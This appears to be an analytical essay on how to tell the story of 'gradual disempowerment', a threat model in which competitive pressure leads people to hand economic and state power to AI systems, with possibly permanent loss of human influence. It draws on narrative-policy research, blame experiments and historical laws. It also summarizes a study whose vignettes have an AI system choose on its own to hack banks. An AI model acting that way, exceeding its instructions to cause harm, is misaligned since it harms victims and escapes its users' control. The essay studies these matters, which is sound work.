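| Decision-makers at every level will come under pressure to involve fewer humans | In the villain's place: competitive pressure |
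| Those who resist the pressure will lose out to those who give in | Would-be heroes, who fail |
| People might use the state and culture to protect their economic power | Possible hero: humanity |
| Companies will use their growing wealth to influence states and public opinion, and will become wealthier still | Near-villain: companies |
| States that live on AI profits will have little reason to represent citizens, while AI gives them more influence over how people behave | Near-villain: states. Victim: citizens, as part of humanity |
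| Nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough | Hero: none. Moral: research, and proposals that the summary does not describe |
| The loss would be global and permanent, and could lead to extinction | Victim: humanity. Plot: the ending |

The summary easily passes the minimum test for a policy narrative because it has a character and refers to policy. The plot is a story of decline, and the costs fall on everyone, as they often do in stories told by people who think they are losing. Several other codes are less certain.

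Companies come closest to being villains because they do something harmful in the story and profit from it, and campaigners are already used to complaining about corporate lobbying. But Kulveit and colleagues write that economic incentives will "push" companies to influence states and culture, so the companies are responding to pressure. One coder might record them as villains because of their actions, while another might record no villain because of that pressure. States are weaker candidates because the summary mentions what governments could do with more influence over their citizens but does not accuse any government of planning to do it.

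The AI systems are not obviously villains either. In most of the summary, they are alternatives that somebody else chooses. They do betray people in the rival story at the beginning, but Kulveit and colleagues bring up that story to move away from it.

The causal mechanism is difficult to record because the NPF's four codes come from Stone, whose table has no cell for complex causes. The nearest code is again "inadvertent." McBeth and colleagues (2012), whom Shanahan and colleagues cite, treated an inadvertent story as one in which nobody is at fault. This definition suits gradual disempowerment better than Stone's, because hers includes carelessness and neglect. But the code doesn't record that the harm comes from interactions among many actors, so an accidental oil spill caused by one ship could receive the same code.

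The story has no hero, since nobody in it successfully resists the pressure. Its moral is also thin. NPF researchers accept a call to action as a moral, and the paper as a whole calls for research and policy to protect human influence and measure how much people have lost. But a legislator who read only the summary would learn that proposals exist, not which policies to vote for.

Smith-Walter and colleagues give a reason to think the missing hero matters. They compared opponents' stories about sanctuary cities before and after July 2015, when an undocumented immigrant shot Kathryn Steinle in San Francisco. They expected a stronger devil shift after her death, but the score did not change significantly. The heroes did change, however. State officials almost disappeared from the role, and Donald Trump, who was not a hero in any of the earlier stories, was one in 23% of the later ones. The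 researchers suggest, but did not test, that a story may be ready to move from the media to an official agenda once it settles on a stable cast, especially if the hero controls an institution that can act. If they are right, the lack of a body with authority over all the competitors weakens the story of gradual disempowerment as well as the remedy.

### Can competition be a villain?

The scores for the summary depend almost entirely on who counts as a villain. With humanity as the only victim and no heroes, the results are:

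| Who counts as a villain | Villains | Devil–angel score | Solidarity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | None (0/0) | +1 |
| Competitive pressure | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Competitive pressure and companies | 2 | −1 | −0.33 |

One decision by a coder gives the summary, which would otherwise have no devil–angel score, the same score as a leaflet that calls every executive in the industry a crook. The decision also lowers the summary's solidarity score from the maximum to the middle of the scale.

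The NPF's founders have not settled whether a process such as competition can be a villain. The chapter by Shanahan and colleagues describes villains as characters "who do the harm", which competition arguably does. The later introduction by Jones and colleagues describes characters as actors and villains as those "responsible for the harm", and it is hard to see how a process could be responsible for anything. Under either definition, competition could not count as a villain on the narrower version of the devil–angel score, because it is not one of the opponents in a debate.

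Coders do count abstractions as characters. In the sanctuary-city study, the permitted characters included public safety, the economy, the US Constitution and "American values". Legislation was the most common hero in opponents' stories before the Steinle shooting, appearing in 35% of them. Public safety was a victim in 41% of the stories that opponents published before President Trump's 2017 order against sanctuary cities. The villains were more concrete, which makes sense because an abstraction is easy to sympathize with but hard to hold accountable. The most common villains were the sanctuary jurisdictions themselves, undocumented immigrants, criminals, local officials, local police and President Obama, all of them people or public bodies.

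Coders may also agree less about villains than about other characters. For *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, Otmakhova and Frermann (2025) had four people annotate US news articles about climate change, choosing at most one main hero, villain and victim in each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for victims, 0.76 for heroes and 0.67 for villains. The study does not show that abstract villains caused the difference, but it suggests that a second coder might well disagree about competition or the companies, even after reading the same instructions. A high percentage of agreement would be weak evidence of reliability, because coders can agree very often that a rare character is absent. In the sanctuary-city study, coders gave the same answer about "American values" 99.2% of the time, but alpha was only 0.746.

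The best solution is probably to record competition as part of the plot and the causal mechanism, and to leave the villain's place empty. Shanahan and colleagues give a similar example, in which an environmentalist tells a business owner a story where business is the hero and competition drives businesses to protect the environment. Competition explains why the hero acts, but it is not itself a hero. In gradual disempowerment, it likewise explains why people who mean no harm act as they do.

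Readers may see competition as an enemy even when the coder records no villain, and the coding would then miss this. A careful study could report both versions of the score and state which rule its coders used for abstractions. It could also ask readers whom they blame.

The choice also affects what kind of story campaigners appear to be telling. Otmakhova and Frermann sort news stories by cultural outlook. In one type, the fatalist story, people are at the mercy of forces they cannot control. A story with an unstoppable force for a villain and no hero sounds a lot like a fatalist one. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is possible, so it would be unfair to call their whole paper fatalist, but a coder who had only the summary might still do so.

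### Misuse as the villain in university policies

A content analysis used the Narrative Policy Framework to study how 59 AI-related documents from 12 US public universities describe students' use of AI. Of the plots, 48.6% were about opportunity, 28.6% about crisis and 22.9% about decline. Faculty and administrators were the most frequent heroes, at 26.2%, while students as victims made up 21.8% of the character codes. AI often appeared as a villain, but mostly because people might misuse it, not because the technology itself was harmful.

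Misuse is an abstraction too, so the study is a precedent for putting something other than a person in the villain's place. But misuse is something a person does, perhaps a student who hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote, and this makes the moral easy to find. Of the policy solutions in the documents, 46.4% were to regulate AI, 39.1% to teach students to use it responsibly, and only 14.4% to ban it. Lecturers and administrators can do all of these things, and it isn't very surprising that university documents cast their own staff as heroes.

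None of this would help much with gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on misuse. If every student followed the rules, the university would no longer have a villain, but its graduates could still lose influence. A story about misuse can describe cheating accurately and still leave out the structural harm.

The study covers only 12 universities and one use of AI, so its percentages are weak evidence of how politicians or newspapers describe the technology. It does show that an institution can readily tell a hopeful story about AI, with heroes and practical solutions, while admitting that something could go wrong.

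### The interpretive objection

Many scholars who study policy stories would not have coded any of these documents. *Narrative Policy Analysis*, which describes an interpretive approach at Southampton, places the NPF within "naturalist" policy analysis, which is roughly analysis modeled on the natural sciences, and notes that most work on policy narratives takes the opposite view. Interpretive scholars prefer methods such as ethnographic fieldwork, in which researchers spend time with the people who tell the stories to try to understand what the stories mean to them.

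The objection, which Jones and colleagues summarise fairly, is that a story's meaning depends on the storyteller, the audience and the occasion as well as the words. On this view, each telling is unique, so counting heroes and villains adds up things that are not really the same.

A coder would record the line about having no plan as "hero: none", but readers might respond to it in different ways. An official at a finance ministry might take it as permission to do nothing, since even the experts don't know what to do. The director of a research foundation might take it as an invitation to pay for research, and a worried student might despair.

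The founders reply that people interpret a story through beliefs that researchers can identify, which makes their reactions partly predictable. For example, Jones and colleagues say that a neutral story about COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020 would have looked good to American liberals and bad to conservatives. Storytellers also use the same few strategies in very different disputes. This reply is reasonable for subjects on which people have already taken sides, but weaker for gradual disempowerment, which most voters have never heard of. Researchers would first have to find out which beliefs matter, since someone who distrusts big companies and someone who distrusts the state could both dislike what the summary describes, for different reasons.

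There is some evidence that coding a story in parts makes readers more consistent. Otmakhova and Frermann's annotators agreed 37% of the time when they chose one label for a whole climate story from a list of 16. Agreement rose to 63% when the researchers worked out the label from the annotators' separate codes for characters, conflict and cultural outlook. An interpretive scholar could object that readers who agree about a story may still misunderstand it.

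The two camps may be closer than this suggests. In *The narrative policy framework*, Jones and Radaelli (2015) discussed a textbook's description of the NPF as a hybrid, perhaps a contradictory one, of postpositivist theory and positivist methods. They compared the NPF with interpretive research on several dimensions and judged the two "quite compatible", though with major differences over what counts as knowledge. Both men have helped to develop the framework, so they are partly defending their own work. But the coding of the executive summary gives them some support, because counting showed where the score breaks down, while deciding whether the companies were villains required an argument about the meaning of "push".

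## Does naming a culprit attract attention or change minds?

Researchers have studied the effect of naming a villain using invented scenarios, tweets, surveys and a mass email to politicians. Naming a culprit seems to help a message spread, and it changes how people feel about the culprit. There is much less evidence that it makes people support a different policy, which campaigners against gradual disempowerment would eventually need them to do.

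### Why people look for a culprit

People tend to think a harm is bigger if somebody meant to cause it. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes two experiments in which the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in 2013. They asked 80 people to read about a chief executive whose poor investment led to lower pay for his employees. Those who thought he had done it on purpose rated the harm to the employees 39% higher than those who thought it was an accident.

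Losing pay is arguably worse when your boss intended it, because you can no longer trust him either. The other experiment left less room for this explanation because participants estimated a sum of money. Ames and Fiske told 55 people about a man who had diverted a river and caused a water shortage, then briefly showed them an itemised list of the damage, which came to $2,862. The average estimate of the total was $2,753 among people who believed he had done it by accident and $5,120, nearly 80% too high, among those who believed he had done it on purpose.

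Ames thought this could distort government spending. A government that overestimates the damage from deliberate harms such as terrorism may have less money left for unintended ones such as global warming. Gradual disempowerment would also be unintended, so campaigners could have trouble convincing people that the harm is large, let alone that someone should prevent it. The samples were small, though, and neither experiment measured participants' views on what a government should do.

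The psychologist Kurt Gray offers one explanation, which he calls a dyadic account of morality. He argues that people think of a wrong as having an agent who acts with intent and a victim who suffers, and that when they can see only one, they tend to look for the other. Researchers at Harvard University and the University of Pennsylvania found something like this in a study that Scientific American also reports. Participants read about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who read that a nurse unplugged her food supply to make money thought Ann was more conscious, and better able to feel pain, than those who read that the nurse took good care of her. Participants also thought Ann was more conscious if the nurse had cut off the food on purpose than if she had done it by mistake. The researchers got similar results when they described the victim as a robot or a corpse.

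This study supports only half of Gray's account, because the participants started with a wrongdoer and saw the victim as having a richer mind. If the other half is right, people who start with a victim will look for a wrongdoer. Readers of a story without a villain might then supply one, and they might disagree about whether the villain is an AI company, the government or the software.

People may not look for a culprit if they don't notice that anything wrong has happened. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) point out that someone who sees an action already knows who did it, but someone who sees only an outcome, such as a broken window, first has to establish whether an agent caused it, because people "blame people, not physics". Most people would see only the outcomes of gradual disempowerment. For example, a claimant might discover that there is nobody left to talk to at the benefits office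 without having seen anyone do anything to cause it.

### Blame in long chains

Gradual disempowerment involves many agents, but each contributes only a little and most are reacting to somebody else. Some recent experiments have looked at how people assign blame in somewhat similar situations.

People blame those who start a chain of actions that ends in harm. *The responsibility of setting a bad example* (2024) reports five studies, with 945 participants in total, in which people blamed someone for the harm done by others who imitated their bad example. The examples ranged from mistreating animals to bullying people online. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) extended this to longer chains in four experiments with 1,777 participants. People traced a sequence of actions back to its origin over two degrees of separation and blamed the person who started it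 for the harm at the end. They blamed that person more if one action set off several others and the harm was worse as a result.

Suppose a supermarket replaces its purchasing staff with an AI system, a rival copies the supermarket, and a third company copies the rival. These results suggest that people would hold the supermarket partly responsible for what happens at the third company. They might go back one step further, to the company that developed the system, which comes before all of its customers. If the developer has millions of customers, the chain has many branches.

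But someone who copies a bully could choose not to, while the third company may have to copy its rivals to stay in business. This competitive pressure gives it an excuse and makes the supermarket's example less important. There may also be no initiator if thousands of companies start to automate in the same year for the same reasons.

*Blame and praise* (2024) reports an experiment in which five voters decided one after another how to divide money between themselves and five recipients. The recipients could then reward or punish each voter, so they acted on their opinions instead of just reporting them on a scale. Overall, the recipients held each voter responsible mostly according to how that person had voted and how pivotal they had been, meaning how much the outcome depended on them. If the account of competition in gradual disempowerment is correct, hardly anybody is pivotal, which is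 a reason to expect less blame.

Both findings could be right. People could judge the thousands of companies that buy AI systems fairly leniently, because no single buyer makes much difference, and be much harsher on the few companies that sell them.

### Blame when an AI system is involved

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whom people blame when an AI system does something harmful. Participants recruited online in the United Kingdom and the United States read about a person who used an AI system and about a theft from bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100.

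In one experiment with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI system decided for itself. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking banks. In another, the user told it only to make money, and it chose to hack banks. In the third, it came up with both the goal and the method. The average ratings were as follows.

| Who decided what | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI |
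|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 |

People blamed whoever had chosen the method, even though the AI system carried out the theft every time. It made very little difference whether the AI system had also chosen the goal.

When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants consistently saw the person as more of a cause than an AI system that had done the same thing. In stories that included a developer, participants also gave the developer a large causal role, even though the developer was the furthest from the theft. Adding a developer lowered the causal ratings of the user but not those of the AI system.

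The result about developers matters most for gradual disempowerment. It suggests that if a campaigner adds an AI company to the story of the benefits office, people may think less about the part played by the director who bought the system, and perhaps less about the ministry that made her want it. The ministry is the only party in that story that could stop ranking offices by cost.

The results also suggest that people could shift blame from users to AI systems as the systems become more independent. If a director tells the software exactly how to decide each appeal, people will probably blame the director. If she only tells it to shorten the queue and leaves the method to the software, they may blame the software, although the league table puts the same pressure on her in both cases.

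All this comes from a story about one theft by identifiable parties. Hacking banks is also a crime, whereas automating an office is legal and often popular, and that difference probably matters. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people about harm involving a human and a machine that acted independently, in driving, medicine and military decisions. People put more blame on a party that had broken a norm than on one that hadn't, and whether the party was human or a machine made no difference in the two studies that tested this directly. In gradual disempowerment, the software and nearly all the people involved keep to the norms.

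People do not always blame machines more than humans. Carro and Lagnado review earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers. But in a study set in agriculture, people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. This research is not a safe basis for predicting exactly whom the public would blame for a slow loss of influence, though AI developers seem likely to get a fair share of the blame.

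### Attention

The best evidence that villains attract attention comes from Twitter. Gehring and Grigoletto (2025), in *Virality*, studied 1.15 million tweets about US climate policy from 2010 to 2021. They used large language models to record whether each tweet cast a character as a hero, a villain or a victim, or mentioned characters neutrally. Then they compared how often users retweeted each kind of tweet.

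Tweets with a villain got the most retweets, 152% more than comparable neutral tweets, while those with a hero got 56% more. Adding a villain to a tweet that already had a hero or victim also increased retweets a lot.

Gehring and Grigoletto found that tweets with characters in these roles spread further even after they accounted for emotional language and differences between authors. Accounting for emotional language matters because people who write about villains tend to use stronger language, and anger could explain some of the spread. They could not assign villains to tweets at random, so other differences may remain. For instance, users may write about a villain on days when a scandal has already drawn interest to the subject. Twitter users who share tweets about climate policy are also not typical voters.

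In a longer summary of the same work, Gehring and Grigoletto report that human characters also made tweets spread further. Whether or not coders would classify competition as a villain, a story that blames it would lack that advantage because competition is not human.

Campaigners also can't always choose whom the public casts as the villain. The same researchers analysed more than 800,000 of these climate tweets and report on VoxEU that users increasingly cast the US government as a villain and corporations as heroes for acting on climate change. Many climate campaigners would have preferred the reverse. In a debate about AI, a story about a reckless company could easily prove less popular than one about a government that stands in the way of progress.

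The kind of blame also matters. *Strategies of Blaming on Social Media* (Hansson, Fuoli and Page, 2023) reports online experiments in which people saw attacks on someone's character as more critical than blame for the bad results of that person's actions. Blame for results suits gradual disempowerment better, because its defenders' strongest claim is about results. "The minister is heartless" is a harsher criticism than "the minister's league table has left claimants with nobody to talk to", but it leaves out the league table that caused the harm.

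### The attention of legislators

Retweets measure public attention, but a campaigner who wants to get a problem on an official agenda also needs the attention of officials, who have their own reasons for reading things. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, tested what gets the attention of US state legislators. Working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI.

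Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some told a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control version gave only background on the think tank. They then recorded whether legislators clicked on the links, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

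The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control version. Expert information did only as well as the stories, which surprised the researchers because people in AI policy emphasize technical expertise so much. It also made no difference whether the email was about economic and geopolitical matters or about social and ethical ones. In Schiff's separate study of Congress, by contrast, only economic concerns passed from the public to policymakers. Legislators may click on a link about ethics even if public concern about ethics doesn't change what they work on.

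The experiment is encouraging for people who want to explain gradual disempowerment to politicians. A careful fact sheet may get as much of a response as a story about a victim. Legislators in states that had not passed a law on AI were more likely to respond, so a new problem is not necessarily at a disadvantage.

The experiment provides little evidence about villains, however, because Schiff and Schiff compared stories with facts, not stories that had a culprit with stories that had none. Rivalry between two countries is closer to a structural cause than a wrongful arrest is, but their account of the experiment doesn't give separate results for the two. The 30% increase is also relative, so it could represent a small number of people if few legislators opened the control email. Clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator will hold a hearing or vote for a bill. Legislators have also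 heard much more about AI since 2021, so a similar email might have less effect today.

### Memory and feelings about the culprit

Gehring and Grigoletto followed their study of tweets with three online experiments on 3,000 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. Participants read short texts that cast characters in some of the most common and most widely shared roles.

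The texts changed what people believed about the characters and how they behaved towards them when they had a real choice. People also remembered the characters and their roles better, but they did not remember the facts any better.

In most campaigns, naming a villain would be reasonable even if people remembered nothing else. If a factory pollutes a river, the factory is the most useful thing to remember. But to understand gradual disempowerment, people need to remember why a company that refuses to automate gets replaced by one that doesn't refuse. A reader who remembers the name of an AI company and forgets about the competition might reasonably conclude that a better company would solve the problem.

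An older experiment gives an idea of how much feelings about a character can change. Jones, in *Cultural Characters and Climate Change* (2013), randomly assigned about 1,500 Americans to four groups. One group read a list of facts about climate change. The others read one of three stories, each about 800 words long, which began with the same facts, followed by a complaint that progress had stalled. All three stories featured the same organisations: the Cato Institute, which favours free markets, the Club of Rome, which favours planning by experts, and the radical environmental group Ecodefense. Each story had a different one as the hero and the other two as villains.

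Jones then asked people to rate the organisations from 0 to 10. Compared with the group that read the facts, people who read the story with the Cato Institute as the hero rated it 0.7 points higher, the Club of Rome 1.3 points lower and Ecodefense 1.6 points lower. Those who read the story with the Club of Rome as the hero rated it 1.2 points higher and each of the others about 1.5 points lower. A few minutes of reading either story therefore lowered the villains' ratings more than it raised the hero's.

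These are fairly large changes, but many participants had probably never thought much about the Club of Rome. People who already have a firm opinion of an AI company or its chief executive may be harder to influence.

### Support for a policy: the Montana bison

People can dislike a company without wanting a law. Adams comes closest to testing whether naming a culprit makes people want one, because her experiment compared intentional causal stories with inadvertent ones. The stories were about a dispute over whether to bring wild bison back to public grassland in eastern Montana, where ranchers graze their cattle.

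Her 778 participants, students at a public university, rated how far they agreed with a set of statements on the subject. Each then read one of five short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Two texts argued for bringing back the bison and two argued against it. On each side, one text had an intentional story and the other an inadvertent one. The fifth was a neutral account for the control group.

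Adams grouped the students by their original views and tested whether each group had changed its opinion. Dividing each test statistic by the square root of the group's size gives a rough measure of how big the change was, in standard deviations. A positive number means the students moved towards the side the story supported.

| Story | Students' original view | Inadvertent story | Intentional story |
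|---|---|---|---|
| For bison | For | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| For bison | In the middle | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| For bison | Against | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Against bison | For | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Against bison | In the middle | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Against bison | Against | −0.05 | 0.26 |

The intentional stories moved students further than the inadvertent ones in all six groups, though most of the effects were small by the usual standards of psychology. The largest effect was among students who wanted the bison back and read that bison advocates were deliberately threatening ranchers' livelihoods, so naming a culprit may help win over opponents as well as please supporters.

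The statistical evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. Adams reports significant changes in five of six groups for the intentional stories and two of six for the inadvertent ones. But she used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily. With the more common two-tailed tests, the counts would be three of six and none of six. She also tested each kind of story only against the control text, not against the other kind. The table suggests a real difference between the two kinds, but it doesn't show that the difference is large.

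Another problem is that the intentional texts add more than an intention. The one in favour of bison accuses ranchers of using misinformation and fear tactics, mentions the threat to tourism, and adds that scientists think there is enough room for the animals. The inadvertent one includes none of this, and instead says that "we" have become used to thinking of bison as livestock and compares bison to elephants. So the intentional story might have worked better because it mentioned the scientists or tourism.

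All four texts call the near extinction of the bison a "tragic mistake". In the intentional stories, the villains' offence is obstructing what the storyteller wants now, and they did not cause the original harm. Campaigners against gradual disempowerment could copy this without being dishonest, by saying that nobody meant people to lose influence and then naming the companies that are lobbying against a particular bill.

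The story about what "we" had become used to shifted the views of students in the middle almost as much as the one about selfish ranchers did, without singling anyone out. It had less effect on students who opposed the bison, and none on those who already supported them. This story is probably the closest in this research to one about gradual disempowerment, since everyone is slightly responsible and nobody meant any harm.

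Adams tested the students immediately after they had read the texts, and she doesn't claim to know how long the effects last. She wonders whether intentional stories lose their force as people tire of "the blame game". Her measure of opinion also mixes statements about policy, such as whether the state should restore bison to public land, with statements about facts, such as whether bison threaten the cattle industry, so a student's score could change even if her view of the policy didn't.

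The book chapter *The Blame Game* (Shanahan, Adams and colleagues, 2014) returned to the persuasive power of intentional stories. It cites several works on bison and the American grasslands, so it seems to draw on the same dispute and should not count as an independent replication.

### Support for a policy: climate and fracking

Jones's stories changed people's views on policy less than their feelings about the characters. Each story promoted a different solution to climate change. The one with the Cato Institute as its hero raised support for its solution, a market in emission permits, by about 0.8 points out of 10. The one with the Club of Rome promoted nuclear power, but people who read it were no keener on nuclear power than those who had read the facts. Their support for renewable energy, which one of the villains promoted, fell by about 0.5 points.

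The stories had little direct effect on how dangerous people thought climate change was. None of them changed how people rated the threat to society, and only the one with Ecodefense as its hero changed how they rated the threat to themselves, by about 0.3 points.

Jones nevertheless concluded that heroes matter, because people who felt more warmly towards the hero also saw climate change as a greater risk and gave more support to the hero's policy. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison between the randomly assigned stories, because how much people liked the hero was not assigned at random. Somebody who was already worried about the climate might like Ecodefense for that reason, and would show the same pattern even if the story had taught them nothing. Jones took account of people's politics and cultural outlook, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

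Five years later, a similar experiment pointed to villains instead. Zanocco, Song and Jones (2018), in *Fracking Bad Guys*, surveyed 1,145 people in Oregon and Arkansas about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock. As before, a control group read a list of facts and three other groups read stories that appealed to different cultural outlooks. The stories had no direct effect on which fracking policies people preferred. But they did change people's reactions to the villains, and those reactions were related to policy preferences. In a conference paper about the same survey, Zanocco and colleagues added that the stories significantly changed reactions to the villains but not to the other characters.

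A story can influence policy preferences through the villain and yet have no overall effect on them if it pushes people in two directions. For example, it might make readers angry with a gas company, so that they want stricter rules, but also annoy them because it sounds like propaganda, so that they want looser ones. The two effects could cancel out. Zanocco and colleagues mention competing effects of this kind. The indirect effect could also be weaker than it looks because, as with Jones's heroes, people's feelings about the villains were not randomly assigned.

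Jones worked on both experiments, and their designs are similar, but their results differ on which character matters. The safest conclusion is probably that characters change how people feel about the characters themselves, and that any effect on their policy views depends on the subject and on who is in the story. Neither experiment shows whether a story needs a villain, because both compared whole stories with lists of facts. To find out, researchers would have to remove the villain from a story and change nothing else.

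### One story or a whole campaign?

Gehring and Grigoletto also asked their 3,000 participants about policy. Reading a single text changed what participants thought of the characters, but it did not change their support for specific policies. This result deserves more weight than Adams's because the experiments were larger and preregistered. Adams may have found more because she asked the same people the same questions before and after, which makes small changes easier to detect, and because part of her scale was not about policy.

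Campaigners could fairly object that nobody expects one text to change a voter's mind. Voters hear the same story for years, from friends as well as strangers, and a villain makes them more likely to hear it again. If each reading changes people's views even slightly, a message that spreads two and a half times as far could eventually matter a good deal. These experiments can't show whether each reading has a slight effect or none. Repetition could also backfire, if Adams is right to suspect that people get tired of blame.

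A villain could also change which policy people want without changing how much they want one. Readers of the intentional story about the benefits office might want the minister to resign, while readers of the structural story might want a law on human hearings. An experiment that asked only whether "the government should act" would record the same answer from both groups. An experiment on gradual disempowerment would be more useful if it asked about the resignation and the law separately, and gave some readers a well-written structural story, which is harder to write than a story about a villain.

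Lewry and Lombrozo (2026) draw a related distinction in their work on how people think about inequality, between judgements about who caused a problem or deserves blame for it and judgements about who can or should put it right. In most of the experiments on villains, participants judge only who did it and how bad they are. But people may think a government ought to fix something that was not its fault. They expect this after an earthquake, for example, and politicians who fail to help can lose their jobs.

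## Have harms without a culprit led to laws before?

Legislatures have passed laws against several harms that no single person caused or intended. Experiments on blame mostly measure what people think a few minutes after reading a text, but a law can take years to pass, so history is a better guide to how structural harms reach official agendas and become rules. The questions worth asking about each case are what structure produced the harm, what story put it on the agenda, whether anybody named a culprit, what rule followed, and what measurable result the rule had.

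### Workers' compensation

In the United States around 1900, a worker injured on the job could claim money only by proving that the employer was negligent. Even then, explains Fishback, an economist at the University of Arizona, the employer could still defend himself by arguing that the worker had known about the danger when he took the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had been careless. About half the families of workers killed in accidents received any money, and the average payment was about a year's income.

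This system required a culprit for every accident, and many accidents had no obvious one. Mine owners paid coal loaders by the ton, so a man who stopped to prop up the roof earned less that day. If the roof fell on him, a court could blame his haste, but paying by the ton encouraged every loader to hurry. The share of Americans working in dangerous industries was also rising.

Trade unions first tried to make employers easier to hold liable. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) counts seven states in 1900 with laws that limited the three defences outside the railways, and 23 by 1911. Over the same period, the number of workplace accident cases in state supreme courts, excluding train accidents, rose from 154 a year to 490. Employers faced more liability and could not predict how much, and a few large jury awards alarmed them. Unions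 were unhappy too, because the new laws had helped injured workers less than they had hoped.

Both sides therefore stood to gain from an exchange in which the employer would pay for every injury and the worker would give up the right to sue. Many employers tried to arrange this privately, but the courts refused to enforce contracts in which workers signed away their rights before an accident, and 28 states had laws to the same effect. Only a legislature could make the exchange binding. Insurance companies also supported the exchange because they expected to sell more insurance. Their workers' compensation premiums rose from zero in 1911 to $114 million in 1920.

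Under the new laws, an injured worker typically received up to two-thirds of his lost wages, whoever was at fault. After a New York court ruled in 1911 that the state could not force employers to join such a scheme, most states made joining optional but took all three defences away from any employer who stayed out. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation. Mississippi was the last, in 1948.

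The laws named no culprit, but blame had a lot to do with their passage. Unions had spent years holding employers responsible in court and in the legislatures, which gave employers more reason to want a system without fault. Social reformers had more influence on how generous each law was than on whether a state passed one.

Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that payments to accident victims under the laws rose by between 75% and 200% as a share of wages or payrolls. Some workers bore part of the cost. According to the Independent Institute, a US think tank, Fishback and Kantor found that wages fell by about 2.2% in coal and 1.6% in lumber, but only 0.3% in the heavily unionised building trades.

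The effect on safety is less clear. One analysis of machinery deaths in 26 states found that the laws reduced them, but a second researcher who added more control variables could not rule out that they had done nothing. In coal mining, the introduction of workers' compensation went with a 28% rise in the fatal accident rate by one estimate and 19% by another. Fishback and Kantor suggest that miners with better insurance worked faster and took more risks, and that checking every room deep in a mine would have cost the owners more than paying the claims. (Figures for non-fatal injuries can't settle the matter. Fishback and Kantor, in *Appendixes*, note that two to ten times as many serious ones appeared in official reports once workers had a reason to report them.)

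Workers' compensation is an encouraging precedent for passing a law on gradual disempowerment, but less encouraging about what the law might achieve. A legislature might find it fairly easy to compensate people whom AI replaces. But even generous payments would not give them back any influence over the economy.

### Road deaths in the United States

Road accidents killed 49,000 people in the United States in 1965. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), car companies had long blamed accidents on drivers and road conditions, and the states, which were responsible for vehicle safety, had accepted this explanation. More than half of the states had no law on vehicle inspection. Drivers do make mistakes, as the companies said, but a car's design can affect whether a driver survives one.

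Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety on 22 March 1965 without singling anyone out. He said that "we" had been practising a form of national self-destruction since the invention of the engine, and complained that the federal government might be acting too slowly. The lawyer Ralph Nader supplied a culprit that November with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about car manufacturers' resistance to safety features. It attracted little notice until it emerged at a hearing that General Motors (GM) had hired private detectives to follow him. GM's president apologised at a Senate hearing on 22 March 1966, saying he held himself "fully responsible" (reprinted in The Auto Channel, 2016). The book became a best-seller.

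Road safety was already on the official agenda before GM apologised. Ribicoff's hearings had begun a year earlier. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress records that President Johnson called for a traffic safety act on 2 March 1966, and that both houses received the administration's bills the same day, nearly three weeks before the apology. The scandal drew a great deal of public attention to Nader's argument, but the dates don't quite fit the story people often tell, in which one man's exposure of a villain produced a law.

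The scandal may well have made the law stricter. The Levin Center describes the final act as much more rigorous than the administration's original bill, and reports that it passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 365 to 0. GM's behaviour had presumably made the industry hard to defend. But the scandal wasn't the only reason, since Ribicoff had also objected to the administration's slow timetable, which would not have required new safety features before the 1970 models.

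Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. It required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles, banned the sale of vehicles that did not meet them, and made manufacturers notify owners of defects. The standards covered features such as seat belts, collapsible steering columns and dual braking systems. On the same day, Johnson signed a second law on state programmes for licensing, inspection and accident prevention. He said the two laws promised to cure "the highway disease", describing the problem without a villain only six months after GM's apology.

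The aftermath of the scandal is more useful for a discussion of blame than the scandal itself. The 1966 act gave the regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), two main powers. It could write general standards for every new car, including cars with nothing wrong with them, and have manufacturers recall defective cars. Congress expected the standards to matter far more. But Mashaw and Harfst show in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that by the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing standards and was concentrating on recalls. It had lost six of the ten court cases about its rules between 1968 and 1978, while judges supported its recalls.

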